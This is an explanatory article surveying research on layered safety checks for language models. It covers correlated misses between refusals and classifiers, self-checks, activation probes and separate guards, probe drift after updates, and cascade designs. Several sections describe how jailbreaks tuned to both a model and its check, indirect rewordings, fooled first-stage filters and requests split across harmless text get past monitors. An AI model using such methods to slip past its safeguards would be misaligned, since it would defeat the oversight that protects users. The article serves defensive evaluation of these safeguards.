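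The main model's refusal training and the classifier act as two checks. If each misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and they fail independently, about 10 attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through and the second check adds nothing. Most real systems should fall somewhere in between. If the two checks have 40 misses in common, for example, 40 attacks succeed. That is four times as many as independence would predict, but the classifier still stops 60 of the 100 that the main model failed to refuse.

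For miss rates *p* and *q* and a correlation *r* between the misses, the general formula is

share that gets past both = *p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

With two miss rates of 10%, this becomes 1% + *r* × 9%:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.33 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Failures can overlap even if the two checks have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any check. Suppose each check misses 2.5% of 800 easy attacks and 40% of 200 hard ones, for a total of 100 misses among the 1,000 attacks. If the checks fail independently within each group, they both miss 0.5 easy attacks and 32 hard ones on average. This is 3.25% of all attacks, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

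*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the overlap between seven defences and found that the difficulty of each harmful behaviour accounted for 71% to 83% of the association between pairs of defences, depending on the statistical model. Replacing one defence with an unrelated one might therefore remove only a small part of the overlap.

Software engineers learned long ago that separately written versions of the same program can't be assumed to fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, which showed this.

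A measured correlation also applies only to the fixed set of attacks used to measure it, while a real attacker can adapt each new attempt to what the system blocked. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore recommends attacking the assembled system, since testing each defence separately doesn't show how robust the combination is.

### The 2024 test of attacks aimed at both

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an attacker targets the check as well as the answer. The main model was usually Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023. They used 100 harmful requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

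An attack tuned only to the answering model, Vicuna, succeeded 95% of the time. The success rate fell to 0% when Vicuna also judged the prompts in a separate call, and to 3% when it judged each prompt together with the reply. The attack made Vicuna comply but didn't stop it from recognising the request as harmful.

Part of that success may have come from a tendency to flag any strange text. Vicuna flagged only 2% of plain harmless requests, but 91% when the researchers attached meaningless text that they hadn't tuned to any model. Llama 3, GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the requests with meaningless text attached.

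The researchers then tuned attacks to both the main model and the check. These are the results of one version, in which every check read the prompt and the reply:

| Check | Harmful answers before the check | Harmful answers after the check | Share stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 57% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 72% | 12% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 1% | 98% |
| Perspective moderation service | 57% | 47% | 18% |
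| Azure moderation service | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 57% | 57% | 0% |

Vicuna's self-check stopped only 8 of 57 harmful answers, which fits the worry about shared weights. But GPT-4's result isn't directly comparable. The success rate before the check is the same for Vicuna, GPT-4 and the three moderation services, which suggests that all five faced the same attack, tuned to Vicuna's judgment. GPT-4's result shows that this attack didn't transfer to GPT-4, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would resist an attack tuned to GPT-4. The 72% for Llama Guard 2 suggests a different attack, so that row isn't directly comparable either.

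Two of the moderation services stopped nothing, even though the attack apparently wasn't tuned to them, so separate weights alone are not a reliable defense.

The checks ranked differently under other versions of the attack. In one, 10% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4 as the check and 21% with Vicuna. In another, Vicuna's self-check reduced harmful answers from 80% to 21%, while Llama Guard 2 reduced them from 44% to 28%. Letting the check read only the reply didn't reliably protect the check, as 67% of attacks on Vicuna then succeeded both with and without its self-check.

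Brown and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Their results show that an attacker can defeat a model and its self-check together, but not that a separate guard is always harder to defeat.

### Judging the request or predicting a refusal

The test above used separate calls, but a probe reads activations from the same pass that leads to the answer. It may therefore detect that the model is about to refuse, which is of little use when an attack has made the model comply.

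Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this possibility on 15 open models with 38 readers, their term for classifiers that score activations. They treat each reader's score as a mixture:

score = *a* × judgment + *b* × plan + noise.

The model's judgment reflects what makes a request harmful, such as its topic and what it asks for. The model's plan is its tendency to refuse. A check that mostly reflects the plan can look accurate on ordinary data, where the model refuses most harmful requests, but it can't catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer.

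The two signals are hard to separate within one model, so the researchers compared pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated how well its reader's scores predicted its own refusals, as an AUROC. The part specific to each model is then

model-specific signal = AUROC for model A + AUROC for model B − 1.

If the reader gave the same scores on both models, scores that predicted A's refusals would get B's wrong. The two AUROCs might then be 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a signal of 0. If each reader's scores predicted its own model's refusals, both AUROCs might be 0.7, which gives a signal of 0.4.

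Latent Guard, one of the activation readers, measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful examples or for harmless ones. Its model-specific signal on reworded prompts was 0.05 at the last token of the user's message and 0.42 at the last token before the reply. The second figure is close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Latent Guard therefore mostly measures the judgment of the request at the first position and the plan for the reply at the second.

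#### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

The researchers next compared each reader with the model's own refusals on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. They had chosen rewordings that made many of the harmful prompts look innocent and many of the harmless ones look suspicious. To make the comparison fair, they set each reader's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused. For the median model, that was about 24 prompts, or 4.5%.

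| Check | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the message | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe at the end of the message | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts just before the reply, while refusals caught 32%. The median gain within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points, and it came from a reader that closely followed the model's decision to refuse. The same pattern held across all 38 readers. No reader had a model-specific signal between 0.18 and 0.25; those above this gap gained 4 to 10 points over refusals, and those below it gained at most 3.

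Training on more examples of harmful and harmless prompts made some probes worse. A linear probe applied just before the reply beat the model's own refusals by 8.2 points when trained on 100 examples of each kind. When trained on 2,000 of each, it followed the refusal decision less closely and fell 2.5 points behind. More labelled examples should have helped if the probe had been detecting harm itself.

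The word-frequency classifier scores only the words and word pairs in a prompt and has no access to the main model. Yet for all 15 models, it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones better than the original Latent Guard did at the end of the message, with a median AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.62. The classifier had 20 times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same number raised its AUROC only to 0.65. A linear probe reached 0.81, but a text classifier that used sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) nearly matched it at 0.79.

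#### What the answered prompts contained

A self-check improves on the model's refusals only if it catches harmful prompts that the model answered. Latent Guard, run just before the reply, flagged 18% of the harmful prompts that counted as answered. Llama Guard 3, a separate model, flagged 19%, so having separate weights gave it almost no advantage on those prompts.

However, most of these "answers" weren't dangerous. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. When another language model reviewed 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted this way, it found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in other words. The 19% therefore doesn't measure the share of truly harmful answers that Llama Guard would stop.

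The study also tested only fairly simple probes at two positions. It didn't test second calls, red flag tokens, or the attention and sliding-window probes that developers now use for long prompts.

### Separate guards can have the same blind spots

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives stronger evidence about requests that models actually answer. The study used three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, which differed only in how directly they stated the aim. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct versions and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if a panel of judge models found that at least one of eight replies complied, and people also checked the panel's labels.

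The table shows how often seven monitors flagged the indirect versions. Each monitor used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered when the wording was softer.

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 321 |
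| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor was better at catching requests that Gemma refused than requests it answered. The three monitors that read Gemma's activations were about three times as likely to flag refused requests as answered ones, which fits the idea that they share Gemma's weaknesses. The attention probe did little better here than the linear one. Three of the four separate guards caught more of the answered requests than any monitor that reads activations. But Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of them, so a separate guard isn't necessarily the safer choice.

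In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. These requests were natural rewordings that no attacker had tuned to defeat the monitors.

Karne traces part of the overlap to a shared shortcut of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt requests. Adding that difference to the activations for indirect requests, without altering their text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard was reacting to bluntness as well as harm.

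Retraining removed much of the blind spot. Qwen3Guard caught 24% of answered requests in a held-out test before retraining and 98% after training on harmful requests in all three wordings. But it then flagged 16% of harmless requests that had indirect wording. Adding harmless examples in all three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1% but lowered detection to 89%. The retrained guard also flagged 9.4% of the harmless questions with alarming words in XSTest, up from 0.4%.

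Shared failures can therefore come from similar training data as well as shared weights, and a developer can reduce them by changing the guard's training data. Karne didn't retrain any probes, so it is unclear whether the same examples would help probes as much.

### Shared context and shared weights

A self-check uses the same weights as the main model, but it doesn't have to see the text that misled the main model. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) compared self-checks with and without that text in AI agents. The experiments inserted false facts, unwanted preferences or instructions into an agent's working information, then measured how often the agent's output reflected them.

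When models reviewed their own output in the same contaminated context, the results varied widely. Contamination fell by 45% at best, did not fall on GPT-4o mini, and rose by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4. A separate call to the same model, without the contaminated context, was more consistent, reducing contamination on all eight models tested by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. On GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 50% to 25%.

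External validation worked even better, with reductions of 50% to 100%. The comparison favours the external method, which Wang describes as an upper bound because it can use clean reference outputs that a deployed system might not have. Each figure also comes from only about 20 trials, and the contamination didn't involve requests for harmful information.

Still, the result favours running a self-check as a fresh call rather than adding a question after the cached conversation, even though a fresh call takes more computation. The model and its check can still fail together because they share the same weights.

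#### How much different weights help

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much models' failures overlap when they share different parts of their training. They started from models with 1 billion parameters that had been pretrained, the long first stage of learning from general text, on 25 different collections of data. Each collection had three models with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

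They then collected 20 replies from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal. The correlations below compare these rates between pairs of models, corrected for random variation in the replies. The last column shows how often a prompt that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
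|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run changed which attack template worked best much more often than new data did. Out of 91 templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs of models from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

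These results suggest that a guard built from the main model's own base may share more of the main model's weaknesses than a guard from another pretraining run would. Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, so it may be a less independent check on Scout than on other models. The evidence is indirect, though, because Chang and colleagues measured refusals in small models and didn't test any safety classifiers. Training a model as a guard also changes its task much more than reordering its safety examples does.

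Studies of language models as judges also find that errors are more correlated between judges built from the same model than between different models, though the correlations are much lower. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges built from the same Qwen model with different training seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These judges assessed answer quality, so the figures may not apply to safety checks.

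Choosing another company's model doesn't ensure independence either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, and concludes that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is.

### When a capable check makes up for the overlap

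A check whose failures overlap more with the main model's can still be the better one if it misses fewer attacks. Suppose the main model fails to refuse 10% of attacks. Its self-check also misses 10%, and the correlation between the two kinds of failure is 0.37. A small separate guard misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.24. By the formula above, 4.3% of attacks get past the main model and its self-check, compared with 6.3% for the main model and the guard. To match the self-check, the guard would have to miss no more than about 16% of attacks. The correlations come from the study of judges, so this example only illustrates the trade-off.

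The case for self-checks is that their judgment can improve along with the main model. A strong model may decode a disguised request that a small guard can't understand. If the main model can't decode it either, the attack is less likely to produce a useful answer.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn found early support for this argument in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025). They asked general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful and compared the answers with those of specialised detectors. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The detector LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful prompts. Some detectors also failed on requests in simple encodings. The specialised systems seemed to recognise familiar attack patterns without understanding the requests.

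The general-purpose models sometimes answered prompts that they had separately classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases, and Mistral Large in more than half. Mariaccia and colleagues suggest self-supervision as a practical interim defence, since a second call to the model could block those answers. Ding and colleagues measured a similar gap between classifying and refusing harmful prompts with jailbreaks.

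Newer results support the argument only in part. Waibl and colleagues found that general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than dedicated attack detectors on three of four jailbreak datasets. On harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, the median false positive rate was 14.2% for general-purpose models and 50.4% for dedicated detectors. However, the best specialised guards did as well as general-purpose models on plain harmful content. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of harmful prompts without flagging any harmless ones.

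PIGuard, a specialised prompt-injection detector, caught 92.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models, because their instructions were about harm and didn't include injection.

Greater ability also reduced false alarms more reliably than it reduced misses. On the jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet's false positive rate fell from 25.6% in version 4.5 to 14.4% in version 4.6, but its detection rate rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of attacks, fewer than the 90.5% GPT-5.2 caught. For one kind of disguised text, the median detection rate was only 10% among general-purpose models and 43% among specialised ones. The two detectors that caught it well also flagged most harmless text in the same disguise.

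All of these models judged prompts from a test set, so the results show how well they understand harmful text, but not whether a prompt that gets past a model's refusals also gets past its check. A capable check also doesn't have to be a self-check. The best monitor in Karne's test was a separate guard with 120 billion parameters, and an operator can also pay to use another company's strongest model as the judge. A separate judge would probably still share some of the model's errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more errors in common.

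## What happens to the check when the model or the policy changes?

When operators replace or fine-tune their main model, or revise their safety policy, they may have to redo part of the safety check.

A separate guard reads text, so an operator can use it with a new main model without retraining it. A prompted self-check needs no retraining either, but changing the main model also changes the classifier. Waibl and colleagues' results for successive versions of Claude and GPT show that a self-check's accuracy can change even when the prompt stays the same. A probe depends most closely on the main model because its weights are fitted to the activations of one version.

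| Check | After a change of main model | After a change of policy | What it needs from the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second call | Test the question again | Edit the question | Text |
| Probe | Realign or refit it, and reset the threshold | Relabel examples and refit it | Activations |
| Red flag token or adapter | Test it, and usually retrain it | Relabel examples and retrain it | Weights |
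| Guard with a built-in policy | Test it on the new model's replies | Relabel examples and retrain the guard | Text |
| Guard that takes a written policy | Test it on the new model's replies | Edit the policy | Text |

### How often probes fail after an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. The probes' tasks were to detect harmful prompts, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to tell XSTest's unsafe questions from its safe ones.

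The study, from June 2026, covered twelve updates. Five were ways of quantising the weights. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instructions, refusals and removing personal information, and three more were the same adapters merged permanently into the weights. The last was a refusal adapter trained on a quantised model. With six layers and five training runs per probe, the study tested 2,520 combinations. Three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which reduced the total.

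Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and any probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

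Quantisation aims to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning aims to change it, which probably explains most of the difference.

Big drops were also more common on some tasks than others, affecting 57% of the combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. These shares include the quantised models. For harmful prompts, the figures imply a share of 50% to 54% for fine-tuning alone. Probes that score replies may be more fragile than probes that score prompts. In a smaller test with 12 combinations, their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the others.

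The updated models still represented the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

#### Predicting and repairing the loss

Duan also tried to predict each probe's loss before testing it on the updated model, from facts such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past results. They helped least with a main model that was absent from the training data, which isn't surprising in a study of two models. An operator with hundreds of probes can use such predictions to decide which ones to test first, but they are unnecessary for a single probe, which can simply be tested.

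To repair a probe without new labels, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix, *A*, that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then scores the converted activations:

repaired score = probe(*A* × new activations).

With a linear probe, the software can multiply *A* into the probe's weights once, so the repaired probe is no larger or slower than the original.

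Duan tested this repair on 216 combinations. Of these, 111 had degraded enough to need it, and it worked on all of them. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half its lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. But the probes for harmful prompts recovered fully, reaching an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

### A probe can keep its AUROC and still fail

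If an update added 1 to every score, AUROC would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but the old threshold could flag many harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim measured this problem in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then kept both unchanged for the new model. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across 18 tests, so Duan's criteria would not have revealed a problem. Yet the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in another.

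The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model replaced the base version. For the service with a million daily requests, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

Operators rarely replace a base model with a chat model under a working probe, however. The four tests that compared successive releases of a chat model are more realistic:

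| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The Mistral update halved the detection rate. An operator who monitored only AUROC or only increases in false alarms would have missed the drop.

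The operator can fix this by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim reported this, it brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Realignment was less reliable. One common way of fitting the matrix left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13 of them. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

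Some probes need less maintenance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved probes from four base models to their chat versions and to reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Duan's probes were also most stable on XSTest, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

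Where a probe takes its activations may also affect how well it works after an update. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship and found that those applied at the text itself transferred from base to chat models with little loss. At the position where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes did worse on the chat version in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. If the same holds for harm, updates could affect a suffix probe more than one that averages over the user's message.

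### Changing the safety policy

Suppose a games company decides to block advice on cheating. An ordinary guard has no category for this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, so a new policy requires new examples and retraining. A probe also needs new labels, though only a few hundred according to Tsatsos. If the check is a second call to the model, the company can instead add a sentence to the question.

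If the company later decides to allow something, it may have to retrain the main model as well as relax the guard. A guard can block an answer that the main model is willing to give, but it can't stop the main model from refusing.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, take a written policy together with the text to judge, and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI tested them with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the same model before it was trained for this task and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. But OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate,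 and that the reasoning takes time and computation. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation.

Other guards differ in how much of a policy they accept. *OwlSight* (2026) could give its own criteria to ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 but had to use Qwen3Guard's fixed categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Shieldstral a full policy with ten kinds of violation, which took ten calls per post because the guard answers one yes/no question at a time.

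#### Do these guards follow the policy?

A guard may accept a written policy and still rely on the idea of harm it learned in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a text violated, which should change the verdict to "safe". An ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a guard designed for user-written policies (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. A general-purpose main model may therefore follow a new policy more closely than a specialised guard.

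Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The table shows how often the list was exactly right:

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
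| About 33 rules built on invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Judging a conversation against a whole list of rules is much harder than deciding whether it is safe. If errors on different rules were independent, a model with 96% accuracy on each of 16 rules would get the whole list right only about 52% of the time. Still, the guard handled complex policies badly unless it received one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, which takes many more calls. The scores exclude the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 refused to judge. A main model with strong refusal training could likewise refuse to judge cases when it checks itself.

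Newer guards are designed to apply written policies faster. The system in *LPG* replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps, which made it about 11 times as fast as a reasoning model of the same size. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first searches a tree of policies for the rules that apply. Its classification step takes 58 milliseconds on average, and the full process takes 240 milliseconds.

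### What happens to a chat model trained as a classifier

An operator could train the main model to classify text under a new policy, but this training can make it a worse assistant. OpenAI compared the gpt-oss-safeguard models with the chat models they came from. The larger safeguard model resisted 80.7% of users' attempts to make it say a phrase that its system message prohibited, compared with 91.2% for the original chat model. The share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about self-harm intent fell from 95.0% to 86.4%.

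Although some scores declined, the larger safeguard model protected its system prompt better than the original (99.3% compared with 83.2%), and performance in other languages hardly changed. OpenAI recommends the safeguard models only for classification and the originals for conversation. It wasn't trying to make one model do both jobs, so a developer who mixed chat examples into the training might see smaller declines.

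A retrained last layer, an adapter or a separate guard avoids this problem, but only the separate guard is also unaffected by updates to the main model. The retrained layer and the adapter depend on that model's activations, so an update can make them less accurate.

### When someone fine-tunes the main model

Companies that host models often let customers fine-tune them. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) notes that the provider doesn't repeat the expensive safety training afterwards, so it relies on the model's refusals surviving fine-tuning, which they may not. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 62% after fine-tuning on harmful data. The drop from 87% to 79% was within the test's margin of error.

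A model's ability to recognise harm seems to survive fine-tuning better than its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly different activations after fine-tuning on harmless data, and attributed the loss of safety to a greater tendency to comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which introduced Latent Guard, reports that even training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal judgment of harm.

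A self-check could therefore keep working after the refusals have weakened, as the red flag adapter did. But these results concern activations, and a fine-tuned model might still answer a safety question badly or ignore the required format. A probe may also need the repairs described above. A provider with 1,000 customised models would have to reset 1,000 thresholds, while one shared guard would not need this adjustment. With 1,000 stored prompts for each model, resetting the thresholds would mean processing a million prompts, about one day's traffic in the earlier example.

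Fine-tuning does the most damage to a probe when developers use the probe's own score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that if the probe stayed fixed during such training, the main model's activations moved across its boundary. Refitting the probe to the changed activations mattered most, and its weights eventually rotated by up to about 90°.

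Fine-tuning the main model doesn't affect a separate guard, but fine-tuning the guard can ruin it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained three guards on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. The test used only 20 prompts and checked for refusal phrases instead of safety verdicts, so the exact figures are unreliable. Training a guard on chat data may also simply teach it to stop giving verdicts. An operator who adapts a guard to a new subject should include labelled safety examples in the training data and test the guard again.

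### What customers of a hosted model can use

Companies that rent their main model through an API usually can't use a probe or an adapter. If the API returns only text, or text with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, they can't calculate SelfGrader's weighted grade either. They can still check the text with a second call to the model or with a separate guard.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the same policy file, as a system prompt, to four models hosted on Amazon Bedrock, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. With this setup, a customer can switch between models without access to their internals. But if the API returns only a written verdict and no score, the customer has to reword the policy to adjust the false positive rate.

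The provider may also replace the hosted model on its own schedule. If the safety check is a second call to that model, the check changes at the same time. A customer who runs a separate guard on their own hardware decides when the guard changes.

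## What is gained by using both together?

An operator that runs its own main model can read the model's activations and also run a separate guard. To save computation, it can run the lighter check on every text and use the result to choose which texts get the heavier one. It can also combine the two checks' scores to catch more attacks. The best-documented system, from Anthropic, uses both methods.

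### What a cascade costs

Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study of Anthropic's models gives the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage forwards to the second. The formula ignores harmful requests because they are too rare to affect the total.

Take a probe that needs 0.1% as much computation as the main model and a guard that needs 25%. If the probe forwards 5% of the traffic, the cascade costs

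0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35%

of the main model's computation. Running the guard on everything would cost more than 18 times as much. The table compares the probe with a small dedicated classifier that costs 2%, each placed in front of the same guard:

| Share forwarded | Total cost, probe first | Total cost, small classifier first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 2.25% |
| 5% | 1.35% | 3.25% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
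| 50% | 12.6% | 14.5% |

The first stage of a cascade can have a higher false positive rate than would be acceptable in a check that blocks text by itself. In the earlier example of a million daily requests, a probe that wrongly flagged 5% would block about 50,000 harmless requests if used alone. In a cascade, those requests are only delayed while the guard model checks them.

The second stage in the 2025 study was a classifier made by retraining the entire main model, so it used about as much computation as the main model. Putting an exponential moving average (EMA) probe or a single retrained layer in front of it cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. To achieve a tenfold saving, the probe can forward at most 9.9% of harmless prompts to the second stage. The probe was the better first stage when the whole check had to use less than 5% of the main model's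 computation, because the retrained layer alone was assumed to use 4.25%.

Some of these cascades were slightly more accurate than the second stage alone. A simple cascade blocks a text only if both stages flag it, so the first stage can remove some of the second stage's false alarms. But it also lets through any attack that either stage misses. If the first stage misses 10% of attacks and the second independently misses 5%, 14.5% get through (1 − 0.90 × 0.95). The operator therefore has to set the first stage's threshold low enough that nearly every attack reaches the second.

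Cunningham and colleagues warn that a fixed test set may hide this weakness. If an attacker gets the first stage to treat a prompt as harmless, the stronger classifier never checks it. The researchers suggest adding the first stage's score to the second's, and letting the first stage decide clear cases, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic and Google later each tested one of these changes.

### From separate classifiers to exchange classifiers

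*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had no probe and used two separate guards. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the main model writes it. Training the guards starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without refusal training writes examples of each kind, and software then translates, rewords or disguises them.

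In a test on chemical weapons, guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. An earlier prototype was much less practical because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. According to Anthropic's updated February 2025 announcement, the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain.

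Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and replies separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report attacks that spread a harmful request across harmless-looking text, and others that produced replies whose meaning was clear only when read with the prompt. These disguises also made the main model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack but only to 49% under another, so a better disguise might reduce the quality of the model's answers less.

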